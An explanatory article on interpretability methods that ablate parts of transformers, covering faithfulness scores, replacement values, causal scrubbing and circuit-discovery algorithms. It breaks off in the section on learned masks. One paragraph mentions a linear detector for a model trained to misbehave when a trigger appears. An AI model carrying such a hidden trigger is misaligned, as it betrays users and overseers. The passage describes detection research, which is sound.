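# Testing what a trained neural network knows by running only part of it

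## What does it mean to run only part of a trained network?

A neural network is a long chain of arithmetic whose constants, called weights, come from training rather than from a programmer. A large language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and gives a score to every word or word fragment that might come next. Something in its weights makes it continue "The capital of France is" with "Paris". But training doesn't record which weights are responsible, and they may be in one place or scattered across the whole network.

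Researchers test what part of a trained network knows by switching off most of the network, running a question through what remains, and checking the answer. They also do the reverse, switching off a small part and testing the rest. Both experiments belong to mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain a model's behaviour by its internal computations. Neurology has a much older version of this method, in which physicians worked out what a region of the brain does from what patients lost after damage to it.

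### The transformer as a graph

Nearly all the models in question are transformers. A transformer cuts its input into tokens (words or pieces of words) and looks up a list of numbers for each one, its embedding. From then on the model keeps a running sum at every position in the text, which researchers call the residual stream. The sum starts as the embedding, and each layer of the network adds to it twice. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, write the update for layer i as

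r(i) = r(i−1) + a(i) + m(i), with r(0) = e

where e is the embedding, a(i) is the output of the layer's attention block and m(i) is the output of its MLP (multi-layer perceptron) block.

Attention moves information between positions. Each attention block contains several heads that work in parallel. A head computes how much weight to give each position it can read from, takes a weighted mix of information from the running sums at those positions, and adds the result to the sum at its own position. The MLP block works on one position at a time. It multiplies the running sum by a matrix, passes each resulting number through a simple nonlinear function, and multiplies by a second matrix to get a list of the same length as the running sum, which it adds back. Each number between the two matrices is a neuron. After the last layer, one more matrix turns the final sum into logits, a raw score for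 each token in the vocabulary.

Each layer only adds to a running sum, so the final sum equals the embedding plus the output of every attention block and every MLP block. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), treats this as central to breaking transformers into parts, because switching off a head then means deleting or changing one term of the sum. But later terms depend on earlier ones. A head in layer 20 computes its term from the sum after layer 19, so a deletion in layer 5 also changes what every later layer contributes.

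A graph records these dependencies. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez et al., 2024) uses a version in which the nodes are the token embeddings, attention heads, MLP layers and logits, and an edge runs from each node to every node that takes its output as input. The graph is very dense because the shared sum gives each node an edge to every node in the layers above. A circuit is a subgraph that connects the input to the output, though researchers mostly use the word for one they believe carries out a particular task.

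Heads and MLP layers are only two of the parts one can switch off. The smallest is a single weight. Larger parts include the neuron, the attention head, the edge between two nodes, the whole attention or MLP block, and the whole layer. Some models also have experts, small sub-layers of which a router activates only a few for each token. The number of parts depends heavily on which kind one chooses. Llama 3.1 8B, a mid-sized open model, has about a thousand attention heads and more than 450,000 MLP neurons. Arora and colleagues divide the model further by counting the same neuron at two positions in the text as two nodes. None of these parts need match the way the model divides up its work, and Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, call dividing a network by its architecture the "naive approach".

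### Keeping a part and removing a part

A component is any piece of the network that can be switched on or off, whatever its size. The components left on form the sub-network, and the rest form its complement. A mask, which is a list of ones and zeros, records which components stay on. A restricted run is a forward pass, the computation from input text to logits, in which only the sub-network responds to the input. The weights keep their trained values.

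As Shi and colleagues point out, a subgraph is not yet a model that one can run. The remaining components still need input from the ones that were switched off, so each missing input needs a replacement value. This can be zero, an average over many texts, or the value the missing component had on some other text. The choice can change the result, so every finding from a restricted run is relative to the replacement value used.

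Isolation keeps the sub-network and switches off the rest of the network, called the complement. If the network still gives the right answer, the sub-network is sufficient for the task. Removal switches off the sub-network and keeps the complement. If the network no longer gives the right answer, the sub-network is necessary. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) measures both as accuracy. A good circuit keeps its accuracy when other values replace the edges outside it, and accuracy falls close to zero when only the complement remains. The paper also compares each of its 75 circuits with 100 random sets of edges of the same size. This comparison matters because a large enough piece of any network might pass by chance. All 75 circuits ranked above the random sets.

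The two experiments, removing a part and keeping only that part, can lead to different conclusions. For example, a model might read the sequence A B C A B and have to predict C. In a small transformer with two layers and no MLPs, an "induction head" in the second layer does this by finding what followed the earlier B. It relies on a head in the first layer, which has already written each token's identity into the next position. Removing the induction head makes the prediction worse, but keeping only the induction head also fails because it has nothing to match. The induction head is therefore necessary but far from sufficient, while the pair of heads is sufficient in this small model, as Barez and colleagues recount.

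The opposite case arises when a model has two heads that can each do the job. Either one passes the isolation test, but removing just one changes nothing because the other still does the job. Large transformers have a lot of this redundancy, so if removing a part has no effect, that is only weak evidence that the part was unused. Brain research has the same problem. *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network* describes the field's usual framework, from historical patients to modern laboratory techniques, as perturbing one element at a time.

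Barez and colleagues observe that a circuit is rarely small, necessary and sufficient all at once, and that it typically accounts for 60–80% of the variance in the behaviour.

### Scoring a restricted run

Whether "the answer survives" is usually a matter of degree, so the test needs a score. Shi and colleagues define a task as a dataset together with a scoring rule. In one of their examples, the model has to continue "The war lasted from the year 1973 to the year 19", and the score compares the probabilities it gives to years that make sense and years that do not. In a grammar example from Arora and colleagues, the score after "The parents" is the logit of "are" minus the logit of "is".

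A raw score says little until one knows how the full model does, and how a model with nothing switched on does. The usual normalised measure, faithfulness, uses both:

F = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

Here m is the task score averaged over the dataset, C is the sub-network run in isolation, M is the full model, and ∅ is the model with every component switched off. Suppose the right verb's logit exceeds the wrong verb's by an average of 4.0 in the full model, 0.5 with every component switched off, and 3.3 in the isolated sub-network. Then F = (3.3 − 0.5) / (4.0 − 0.5) = 2.8 / 3.5 = 0.8. The same formula can score the complement, which is what remains when the sub-network is removed. If the complement's average logit difference is 0.85, its score is 0.35 / 3.5 = 0.1. An ideal circuit would score 1 in isolation, and its complement would score 0.

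Subtracting the baseline can change the score considerably. On a test with two choices, guessing earns 50%. If the full model gets 90% and the sub-network 60%, the plain ratio is two-thirds, but F is 10/40, or 0.25. Barez and colleagues define their sufficiency score as the plain ratio, so scores from different papers are not always comparable.

F can exceed 1 if the complement was pulling towards the wrong answer, so it isn't a percentage of knowledge recovered either. And because F compares averages, errors can cancel. Suppose the full model prefers the right verb by 4 logits on each of two sentences, and the sub-network prefers it by 10 on the first and by −2 on the second. Both average 4, so F is 1, yet the sub-network gets the second sentence wrong. Shi and colleagues avoid this by comparing the model and the circuit on each example before averaging. Their score is a distance, so a lower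 number means a more faithful circuit. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, notes that researchers often define faithfulness "ad hoc", and distinguishes how well a circuit performs from how closely it matches the model.

Arora and colleagues' work on Llama 3.1 8B shows what a good result looks like. They ranked neurons by estimated influence on the verb score, using 300 pairs of sentences for each of four sentence patterns, and tested on 40 held-out pairs. A small set of about 200 neurons was enough for near-perfect scores in both isolation and removal. But the comparison switched off only MLP neurons and left the attention heads working as usual, so these neurons were enough only in combination with all of the model's attention and with the other MLP neurons set to average values.

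### Classifier probes

There is another common way to look inside a model, which is to train a small classifier on its activations, the numbers its components produce while it processes a text. To build such a probe, one records the activations at some layer for many sentences, labels each sentence (singular or plural subject, say), and fits

ŷ = g(Wh + b)

where h is the list of activations, W and b are newly trained numbers, and g converts the result into a predicted label ŷ. If the probe labels new sentences correctly, one can read the subject's number out of that layer.

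Barez and colleagues point out that the information a probe finds may be left over from earlier processing and not used by any later layer. A probe may also be detecting something that merely correlates with the property, as word frequency does with part of speech. And a flexible enough probe can fit noise. A standard check for fitting noise trains the same probe on random labels and subtracts its accuracy on those from its accuracy on the real ones. Checks of this kind can't show whether the model uses the information, because the probe never changes anything in the model. "Amnesic" probing tests this by deleting the direction that the probe found from the activations and measuring whether the model's behaviour changes, so it is a form of removal.

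Sometimes it is enough to read information out of a network. Barez and colleagues describe a simple linear detector for a model trained to misbehave whenever a trigger appears in its input. The detector separated triggered from ordinary inputs almost perfectly (over 99% on AUROC, a standard measure of separation), which is all a safety filter needs. But it doesn't show how the misbehaviour comes about.

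Running only part of a trained network doesn't require a second classifier, which could confound the result. The part that runs keeps its trained weights, and the model's own final matrix converts its output into the model's vocabulary. This advantage is weaker when gradient descent picks the mask that determines which parts run, because the search can then fit the task to some extent.

### Double dissociation

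Removing part A of a model could ruin its arithmetic and leave its grammar intact even if A is not specifically responsible for arithmetic. Neurologists call this pattern a single dissociation, and they distrust it. Damasceno (2010) explains in *Methodological issues and controversies in research on cognitive disorders* that it may only reflect a difference in difficulty between the tasks. Arithmetic may be the more fragile skill, which any damage would impair first.

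Removing part A of a network may ruin arithmetic and spare grammar only because arithmetic is harder. To rule this out, researchers can look for a part B whose removal ruins grammar and spares arithmetic. Difficulty alone cannot explain both results, because each task would have to be harder than the other. Hans-Lukas Teuber introduced the term "double dissociation" for this pattern in 1955, though the idea goes back to the French physician Jean-Baptiste Bouillaud in 1825. In the textbook case, somewhat simplified, patients with damage to Broca's area struggled to produce speech but could understand it, while patients with damage to Wernicke's area produced fluent but jumbled speech and understood poorly.

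The tests must be designed as carefully as the lesions. Damasceno gives the example of memory, where the left temporal lobe handles mainly verbal material and the right mainly material that is hard to put into words. Showing this difference requires one test that is as verbal as possible and another that is as non-verbal as possible, but both must otherwise demand the same kind of remembering. Two widely used memory tests don't meet this standard. Comparing a language model's results on a multiple-choice science quiz and a free-form translation exercise has the same problem, because the format differs along with the skill.

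Researchers now run such experiments on language models, at a much larger scale than is possible with hospital patients. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) identified neurons for each of 46 tasks in six models and measured how removing one task's neurons affected every other task, for a total of 2,070 ordered pairs of tasks. Removing language neurons introduced grammatical errors but largely preserved reasoning. When neurons for physical reasoning were removed, the models produced well-formed sentences with wrong conclusions.

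Researchers have long disputed how much a double dissociation proves. Teuber thought one was necessary to prove conclusively that a function has a location. *Systemic neuropsychology* points to a substantial literature in which double dissociations emerge from distributed systems that have no separable modules in any strong sense, including connectionist networks, the forerunners of today's models. *Double Dissociation and Isolable Cognitive Processes* damages a simple electrical system piece by piece and argues that double dissociations will typically fail to reveal modules even where they exist. The objection to inferring modules from a double dissociation seems logically right to me, but a double dissociation still shows that the two parts are not interchangeable and that the model does not use all its parts equally for everything.

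### Three claims of increasing strength

The claim that a model "stores" a fact in certain neurons may mean any of three things, and each needs different evidence.

The weakest claim is that the part can produce the answer alone, and running it in isolation tests this directly. If a few hundred neurons still complete "The capital of France is" with "Paris" when the other neurons are fixed at their average activations, the claim is true. The intact model may still get its answer another way, with these neurons contributing little.

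A claim about the intact model has to say that the model needs the part, and testing that requires removing the part. The model may not need a part that succeeds in isolation, as the two redundant heads show, and it may need a part that fails in isolation, as the induction head shows. Removing a part also doesn't establish what the model needs it for, since switching off a component that every sentence depends on will destroy the answer "Paris" along with everything else.

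The storage claim is stronger because it requires the part to hold this knowledge for every way of asking, and to hold little else. Barez and colleagues measure this second requirement, specificity, by dividing the absolute effect of an intervention on the target behaviour by the sum of its absolute effects on the target and on a set of control behaviours. If removing the neurons lowers the score for France's capital by 0.6, and the scores for Italy's capital, France's language and France's currency by 0.1 each, specificity is 0.6 / 0.9, or about 0.67. If all four scores fell equally, it would be 0.25. The result depends heavily on the controls, and testing only distant topics will inflate it.

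The "every way of asking" condition is harder to meet, because researchers usually start the search for a sub-network from a narrow set of prompts. *Subsets and quotients in interpretability* notes that researchers often choose a part of a network because it explains behaviour very well on some inputs, and that they learn little about other inputs. Neurons found with "The capital of France is" may matter for that sentence pattern as much as for the fact. To support the storage claim, the same neurons would also have to matter when the question is which city houses the French government, or which country has Paris as its capital, or when the whole exchange is in Spanish.

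## What should replace the parts that are switched off?

The components left on in a restricted run still need input from the ones that are off, so researchers have to choose replacement values. Even leaving a component's term out of the running sum is such a choice, because it is the same as adding zeros. The field's word for switching a component off and replacing its output is ablation. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, write a restricted run as

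F(x) = M(x | do(a = ã)) for every a outside C

where x is the input, M is the full model, C is the sub-network left on, a is the output of a component outside it, and ã is the replacement value. The "do" means that the experimenter sets the value by hand. The formula leaves ã open, and the choice can decide which part of the network appears to produce the answer.

### A worked example

Suppose a model's score on a prompt is the sum of contributions from two parts, A and B. Part A always adds 2. Part B adds 4 on the original prompt and 0 on an altered prompt that lacks the relevant clue, for an average of 2. The full model therefore scores 6 on the original prompt.

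If zeros replace the parts that are switched off, B alone scores 4 and A alone scores 2. With both parts off the score is 0, so the faithfulness formula gives 4/6, or 67%, for B and 2/6, or 33%, for A.

If averages replace the parts that are off, the score with both parts off is 2 + 2 = 4. B alone scores 6, because A's average adds the other 2. A alone scores 4, the same as with both parts off. B's faithfulness is now (6 − 4) / (6 − 4), or 100%, and A's is 0%.

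| Replacement value | Both off | A alone | B alone | Faithfulness of A | Faithfulness of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 2 | 4 | 33% | 67% |
| Average | 4 | 4 | 6 | 0% | 100% |
| Value from the altered prompt | 2 | 2 | 6 | 0% | 100% |

Only the replacement values have changed. An average keeps whatever is constant across the prompts. A adds 2 every time, so its average is 2, and replacing it with that average has no effect. Replacing parts with zeros shows which ones make up the score of 6, while replacing them with averages shows which ones make the score higher on the right prompt than on similar prompts.

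The result also depends on which prompts go into the average. If the researcher averaged over right prompts only, B's average would be 4, and switching B off would have no effect either.

### Zeros, averages, noise and swapped-in values

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how GPT-2 small, a language model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each, continues "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". This task is called indirect object identification. When they replaced heads' outputs with zeros, the results were noisy. They suspected that later components use a head's average output as a fixed offset, which a zero would remove along with the head's information.

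They instead used averages over sentences with three unrelated names, such as "When Gary and Nora went to the store, Naomi bought flowers for". Sentences of the original kind all repeat one name, so averaging over them would preserve the fact that a name has been repeated, which is most of what the model needs to work out. They also took a separate average for each sentence template, since the same position may hold a verb in one template and a noun in another.

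Averaging a component's values over a wider set of texts preserves less information about the task. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) froze switched-off components at their average over all the Python code used in the model's training. One of their tasks is to close a string with a single or a double quotation mark, depending on which opened it. Their average would mostly lose the information that a string is waiting to be closed, which an average over only this task's prompts would keep. The sub-network therefore has to produce more of the behaviour itself.

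Noise is added to the original value instead of replacing it. In a well-known experiment on factual recall, which Li and Janson (2024) describe in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, researchers added random numbers to the embeddings of the subject, for example "Eiffel Tower" in a sentence about its location. When Li and Janson repeated the experiment on GPT-2 XL, noise lowered the average probability of the correct answer from 30.6% to 12.3%, whereas replacing the subject with a constant lowered it to 8.7%. Noise that is small compared with the numbers it disturbs may have no effect.

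Researchers can also replace a component's output with its output from a run on another prompt. This is called resampling when the other prompt is chosen at random, and activation patching when it is an altered version of the original. The altered prompt usually differs from the original by only a few words, so the swap removes only the information that differs between them.

In *Function Induction and Task Generalization*, Ye, Jia and Ren (2025) showed Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google, sums whose answers were all one too high, such as 1+1=3 and 2+2=5, and then asked it to solve a new one. After 16 examples, the model gave the off-by-one answer 86% of the time. They then replaced the outputs of six attention heads with the outputs the same heads produce when the examples are ordinary sums. Off-by-one accuracy fell to 0%, and the model gave the ordinary answer every time. Doing the same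 to six random heads had little effect. The model went back to correct arithmetic rather than producing nonsense, which is good evidence that these heads carry the "+1" and not something that arithmetic in general requires.

Swapped-in values can also push the model toward a wrong answer. One of Miller and colleagues' tests uses a circuit for recalling which of three sports an athlete plays. When everything is replaced with averages, the model is right about a third of the time, the same as guessing. With values from an altered prompt, it is right 0% of the time, because the altered prompt always names an athlete from a different sport, so the swap replaces the right answer with a wrong one.

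### Choosing the value by optimisation

Li and Janson call these two effects deletion and spoofing. Deletion is the loss of information about the input. Spoofing is the harm done by the replacement value itself, either because it makes the model treat the input as a different input or because it conflicts with the other components in a way that never occurred in training. An experimenter who wants to know how much a component matters is interested only in deletion.

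Their solution is to look for the least harmful constant. For a component A they choose

a* = argmin over a of E[L(M_A(X, a), M(X))]

where M_A(X, a) is the model's output on input X when A's output is fixed at a, L measures how far that output is from the full model's, and E averages over the task. In practice they start from the average and improve it by gradient descent.

No other replacement that ignores the input can do less damage than the optimal constant, a*. The expected damage from a random replacement is an average of the damage from each possible value, and an average can't be lower than its lowest member. Any extra damage from zeros, averages or random swaps must therefore be spoofing. On the indirect-object task, for the median component, the damage with a* was only 11.1% of the damage with zeros, 17.7% of the damage with random swaps and 33.0% of the damage with averages.

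The choice also affects how good a circuit looks. With 1,000 connections left on, the best circuit under optimal constants came 62% closer to the full model than the best under averages, and 32% closer than the best under altered prompts. Li and Janson also rescored the circuit that Wang and colleagues had found by hand. Under the other replacement rules, a computer search found smaller circuits with about 85% less error than the hand-found one. But under optimal constants, the best circuit of the same size had only 29% less error, so the hand-found circuit was close to the best available.

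In the factual recall experiment, optimal constants showed more clearly where the answer comes from. Li and Janson corrupted the subject and then restored the outputs of five neighbouring attention layers at the last word. When they used noise to corrupt the subject, restoring the best group of layers recovered 20.2% of the lost probability, while restoring groups in the middle of the network, around layers 15 to 23, recovered 7.0% on average. When they used the optimal constant, the figures were 42.6% and 1.7%.

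An optimal constant is still not neutral, because it can supply anything that all the prompts in the task have in common, though it can't indicate which prompt the model was given. In the worked example, a constant fitted on right prompts alone would be 4 for part B, so B would look useless. Some spoofing may also remain because, as Li and Janson acknowledge, every possible value may convey at least a little information to the model.

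### Restricting what a component may read

Switching off a head changes the running sum for every later component. A more precise experiment changes the input to only one of them. If head 5 feeds both head 9 and the final logits, the researcher can give head 9 the replacement value and the logits the original. This cuts the connection between heads 5 and 9 (an edge in the graph) but leaves head 5 on.

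The replacement can be more precise still, because an attention head uses the running sum in three ways. It computes a query at the position where it writes, and a key and a value at every position it can read. The match between query and key determines how much the head attends to a position, and the value is the content it copies from there. Wang and colleagues used a method they call path patching to replace only the connections into the queries of the heads that copy names, and found four heads that mattered. When these four heads' contribution to the queries came from an altered prompt, the name-copying heads attended more to "John" and less to "Mary", which showed what the four heads do.

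Researchers may also keep a component on at only some token positions, or stop the last position from receiving information from earlier positions after a certain layer. Li and Janson did the latter by fixing the output of every later attention block at the last position while leaving the MLP blocks running. In GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers, the restricted model's predictions were almost identical to the full model's when the cutoff came at about layer 35 or later, because the last position already held nearly all the information needed from the earlier words.

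A sub-network can look much better than it is if the test leaves on connections outside it. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* tested the connections shared by its circuits for copying a sequence. With only those connections on, accuracy was between 0.12 and 0.62, depending on the model. The paper then kept every outgoing connection of the same components, as most studies do, and accuracy rose to between 0.51 and 0.99. In the largest model, the extra connections raised accuracy by 0.85.

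The test is also less strict in the opposite direction. The researcher runs the model on the altered prompt, inserts the circuit's outputs from the original prompt, and checks whether the right answer returns. Miller and colleagues point out that the restored information can then travel through connections outside the circuit.

### Causal scrubbing

Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022) is the strictest test in use. It requires a hypothesis about what information each component carries, and replaces each component's output with one that should be equivalent if the hypothesis is true.

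Suppose a model takes three numbers as input. According to the hypothesis, component A computes whether the first number exceeds 3, component B computes whether the second does, and component D computes whether either is true, while component C and the third number don't matter. In the inputs (5, 6, 7) and (8, 0, 4), the first number exceeds 3 both times, so A's output on one input should work just as well in a run on the other. B's outputs are not interchangeable, because 6 exceeds 3 and 0 doesn't. C's output can come from any input. The algorithm works backward from the model's output to its input, making all the permitted swaps at once, with a fresh random choice at each step. If the hypothesis is right, the model should perform as before.

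Ordinary isolation changes only the parts of the network outside the chosen sub-network. Causal scrubbing also scrambles activations inside it, so a hypothesis that identifies the right heads but misdescribes what they do can fail the test. Redwood Research tried it on a small model that checks whether brackets balance. Hypotheses that combined two claims about the model recovered 84% and 88% of its performance, and one that combined all three claims recovered 72%. A simple hypothesis about induction heads in a two-layer model recovered 35%. The team raised this to 86% by allowing the heads to use more information, such as by matching three consecutive tokens instead of one.

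Few researchers have used the full method since, partly because it takes so much computation. A complete test gives every path through the network its own copy of the input, and the number of paths grows exponentially with depth. In each layer of GPT-2 small, a path can go through one of the 12 attention heads or none, and then through the MLP block or around it. That makes 26 options per layer and 26¹² (about 10¹⁷) paths through the 12 layers, before counting token positions. Miller and colleagues left path-level tests out of their study for this reason.

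Buck Shlegeris, one of the method's inventors, gave other reasons in a later comment on the post. He said that the method is a nuisance to implement, that it makes explanations look bad (in his view because they are), and that the field had little interest in checking its explanations this way. He added that the poor scores helped persuade the team to give up interpretability research. Another commenter replied that people had used the method on toy models with decent success. Even a high score does not prove a hypothesis. For example, if the hypothesis leaves out components that suppress the behaviour, scrubbing them can raise the score and hide the omission.

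### The indirect-object circuit

Most studies of replacement values return to the circuit that Wang and colleagues found in GPT-2 small, which has 26 attention heads in seven groups. In its main steps, some heads detect that "John" has already occurred, and the four heads that path patching identified pass this information to the "name mover" heads, which shift attention away from "John" and copy "Mary" to the output. The other groups include heads that work against the right answer and eight backup heads that take over when the name movers are switched off.

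Wang and colleagues measured the logit of the right name minus the logit of the wrong one, which averaged 3.56 in the full model. They then isolated the circuit's 26 heads by replacing the outputs of the other heads with their averages over the three-name sentences. The result differed from the full model's by 0.46, so they reported that the circuit achieves 87% of the model's performance. That figure also depends on the MLP blocks, which all stayed on. The model can't do the task without the ones after the first layer.

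Miller and colleagues ran the same circuit on the same task and changed one detail of the procedure at a time. The score rose when they switched off connections instead of whole heads. It fell when they used values from individual three-name sentences instead of averages, and when they stopped distinguishing token positions. Some combinations gave scores above 100%. Others gave scores below 0%, which means the circuit preferred the wrong name. The version closest to Wang and colleagues' claim, with specific connections at specific positions, had a median score well above 100%, which indicates that the rest of the network pushes towards the wrong answer.

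Even the method of averaging changed the score. Wang and colleagues averaged the logit differences over all prompts, then divided the circuit's average by the full model's. The alternative is to take the ratio for each prompt and then average the ratios. If the full model scores 4 and 0.5 on two prompts and the circuit scores 3 and 1, the first method gives 2 / 2.25, or 89%. The second gives the average of 75% and 200%, or about 138%. On the real data too, averaging the ratios gave much higher figures, and a few individual prompts scored tens of thousands of per cent. The score also depended on the order of the names and rose with the number of sentences averaged.

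Some of these versions are better tests than others. Miller and colleagues say that a circuit described as a set of connections should be tested by switching off connections, and that one described at particular positions should be tested at those positions. By that standard, the original test was too coarse. But they see no generally correct choice of replacement value. Path-patching experiments independently show that the circuit's heads do something for this task, but the 87% figure depends on both the heads and the test procedure.

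### When the right answer is known

Miller and colleagues tested whether there is one true circuit that some procedures measure better than others. They used models whose workings are known exactly, built with Tracr, a tool that compiles a short program into the weights of a tiny transformer without training. One such program reports, at each position, what fraction of the characters so far are "x". For the input y, x, z, x, w, it gives 0, 0.5, 0.333, 0.5, 0.4.

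In this model, the program uses one connection from the input to an attention head only to get each token's position. The third token is third in every input, so replacing the connection's value with one from another input doesn't change the program's output, and the connection isn't part of the circuit. Replacing the value with zero removes the position and makes the program fail, so under that test the connection is part of the circuit. The model therefore has two true circuits, one for each replacement value.

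This had already led to a mistaken conclusion. Earlier researchers had tested three automatic methods for finding circuits, all of which searched using swapped-in values or an approximation to them. The researchers graded the results against the circuit that is correct when switched-off parts are set to zero, so the methods seemed to make errors. When graded against the circuit that is correct for swapped-in values, and adapted where necessary to work on connections, all three methods recovered it perfectly.

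Miller and colleagues conclude that "the task cannot be separated from the ablation methodology". For the indirect-object task, they recommend replacing the switched-off parts with zeros if the circuit should include the decision that a name comes next, and with averages if it should include only the choice between names. The same applies to facts. If the average comes from many prompts about capitals, the replacement values already contain the information that the answer is a capital. If a sub-network then produces "Paris", the result shows only that it can pick the right city for France.

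### Results from 2025 and 2026

Newer work on larger models mostly confirms this. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) found its circuits using values from altered prompts, then tested some of them using averages. On a task of completing a Python function's documentation, accuracy fell to 0.00 for the circuits in Gemma 3 1B and Llama 3.2 3B, while one in Llama 3.2 1B still scored 0.92. A reader could not have predicted the two failures from the original scores alone. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* found something similar when it added a further set of connections to the shared core of its copying circuits. In the largest model, this raised accuracy by 0.756 with values from altered prompts, 0.141 with averages and 0.004 with zeros.

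Other conclusions stay the same when the replacement changes. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, compared the effects on a task of removing its own circuit and removing another task's circuit. They reached the same conclusions with zeros and with averages. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) looked for the backup heads in GPT-2 small under four replacement rules. It scored each ranking by the probability that it places a true backup head above some other head, so 0.5 is chance. Ranking heads by the effect of removing each one alone scored between 0.603 and 0.753, depending on the rule. The paper's own ranking, which takes into account what else is already off, scored between 0.941 and 0.974.

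The difference probably arises because isolating a small circuit puts artificial values almost everywhere in the network, while removing it puts them in only a few places. Consistent with this, *Circuit Condensation* reports that the ordinary circuits that survived a change of rule had generally kept most of the network's connections. The smallest and most striking circuits therefore most need testing under a second rule. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) includes such a check. It fixes the set of heads in advance and reports their effect under removal and under swaps in both directions, without assuming that one circuit will be right for all of these tests.

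## How is the sub-network to keep chosen?

A network with n components has 2ⁿ possible sub-networks, because each component can be on or off. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, so there are about 2 × 10⁴³ possible sets of heads. It also has roughly 32,000 connections between components, and the number of possible sets of connections has more than 9,600 digits. Nobody can test them all, so every method for choosing a sub-network is a shortcut that may miss the best one.

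The most obvious shortcut is to switch off one component at a time and keep those with the largest effects, but this ignores how components work together. In the indirect-object circuit, for example, the backup heads compensate when the name movers are switched off, which makes the name movers seem less important than they are. In *Slaying the Hydra*, Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026) measured an effect of 0.14 for the name movers and 0.74 for their backups. When they held some later components at their original values to prevent compensation, the order reversed, with 1.16 for the name movers and 0.60 for the backups.

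### Cutting connections one at a time

ACDC, short for Automatic Circuit DisCovery, tests each connection with its earlier cuts still in place. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023) designed it in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* to automate what researchers had been doing by hand. The algorithm starts with the whole graph and works backward from the output. One at a time, it replaces the value of each connection into the output with the value from an altered prompt, then runs the model. If the prediction barely changes, the connection stays cut. The algorithm repeats this for the connections into each earlier component until it reaches the input.

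To measure the change in the prediction, ACDC uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the full model's probabilities P and the sub-network's probabilities Q:

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(t) log(P(t) / Q(t)), summed over all tokens t

D measures how much the sub-network's output differs from the full network's, and it is zero when the two agree exactly. ACDC cuts a connection if the cut raises D by less than a threshold τ. Suppose τ is 0.01 and D is currently 0.050. ACDC keeps a cut that raises D to 0.053 and undoes one that raises it to 0.090. Small increases can add up because the algorithm compares each cut only with the state just before it. Five hundred cuts that each add 0.003 would raise D by 1.5.

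When two heads are redundant, ACDC cuts the first one it tests and then has to keep the second. The resulting sub-network is sufficient, but which head it contains depends on the order of testing. Conmy and colleagues report one case where the order affected their results.

ACDC kept 68 of GPT-2 small's 32,000 connections on the task of continuing "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a later year. Earlier researchers had found all 68 by hand, and these connections included all five types of component in their circuit. ACDC is worse at finding components that work against the right answer. In the indirect-object task, it found attention heads of this kind only when its threshold was very small, and it then kept many more connections as well.

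### Estimating effects with gradients

ACDC has to run the model again for every connection it tests. Attribution patching estimates all the effects at once. It uses the gradient, which says how fast the task score L would change if one changed a component's activation a slightly. For an original prompt x and an altered prompt x′, Li and Subramani write the estimated effect of swapping in the altered value as

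ê = (a(x′) − a(x)) · ∂L(x)/∂a

Suppose a component outputs (3, 1) on the original prompt and (1, 2) on the altered one, and the gradient is (0.5, −0.2). The output changes by (−2, 1), so swapping in the altered output should change the score by about (−2 × 0.5) + (1 × −0.2) = −1.2.

One backward pass, the same computation that training uses, gives the gradient for every component. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (Syed, Rager and Conmy, 2023) applied the formula to connections and called the method edge attribution patching (EAP). EAP needs two forward passes and one backward pass for each pair of prompts, however many connections there are. The researcher then ranks the connections and keeps as many of the top ones as desired.

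The estimate assumes that the score changes linearly with a component's activation, and it fails badly where the score is flat. Suppose the score equals the activation up to 2 and then stops rising. The activation is 4 on the original prompt and 0 on the altered one, so swapping in the second value would lower the score from 2 to 0. But the gradient at 4 is zero, so the estimated effect is zero.

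*Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024) repairs this with integrated gradients, in a method called EAP-IG. It blends the embeddings of the two prompts, z and z′, in m steps and averages the gradient over the blends:

ê = (a(x′) − a(x)) · (1/m) Σ ∂L(z′ + (k/m)(z − z′))/∂a, for k = 0 to m − 1

The paper uses m = 5. In the example, if the activation changes linearly with the blend, it takes the values 0, 0.8, 1.6, 2.4 and 3.2. The gradient is 1 at the first three and 0 at the last two, so its average is 0.6. The estimate is (0 − 4) × 0.6 = −2.4, which is close to the true −2, and more steps would bring it closer.

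Averaging over blends also makes it possible to use KL divergence as the score. The full model's divergence from itself is zero, the minimum possible, so the gradient at the original prompt is zero for every connection and plain EAP can't rank them. The blended prompts don't have this problem. *Beyond Patching* (2026) points out that KL divergence has another advantage, because researchers often judge the finished circuit by it too.

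Another variant, RelP, which Arora and colleagues used in their work on neurons, changes how gradients pass through the model's nonlinear parts. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, object that an activation need not move evenly as the prompt changes. Their version multiplies each gradient by the distance the activation moves in that step, and the circuits it finds vary less from one sample of prompts to the next.

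All these scores are estimates and can be inaccurate. Syed and colleagues compared EAP's estimates with the measured effects in a small model that completes Python documentation. The correlation was weak (R² = 0.27), and the estimates were typically about twice the measured effect. EAP still matched hand-found circuits better than ACDC did on two of three tasks, because a ranking only has to put the right connections near the top. However, Conmy and colleagues warn that the hand-found circuits probably include some unnecessary connections and omit some important ones, so they are an imperfect standard.

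### Learning a mask

One can also let gradient descent choose the components. The model's weights stay frozen, and training adjusts only the mask m, which has one entry for each component. The objective is

minimise E[D(M(x)‖M_m(x))] + λ Σ mᵢ

where M is the full model, M_m is the model with the mask applied, and D measures how far apart their outputs are. The second term is a sparsity penalty, a charge of λ for every component left on. If λ is 0.01, a component that reduces D by 0.03 is worth keeping and one that reduces it by 0.002 isn't.

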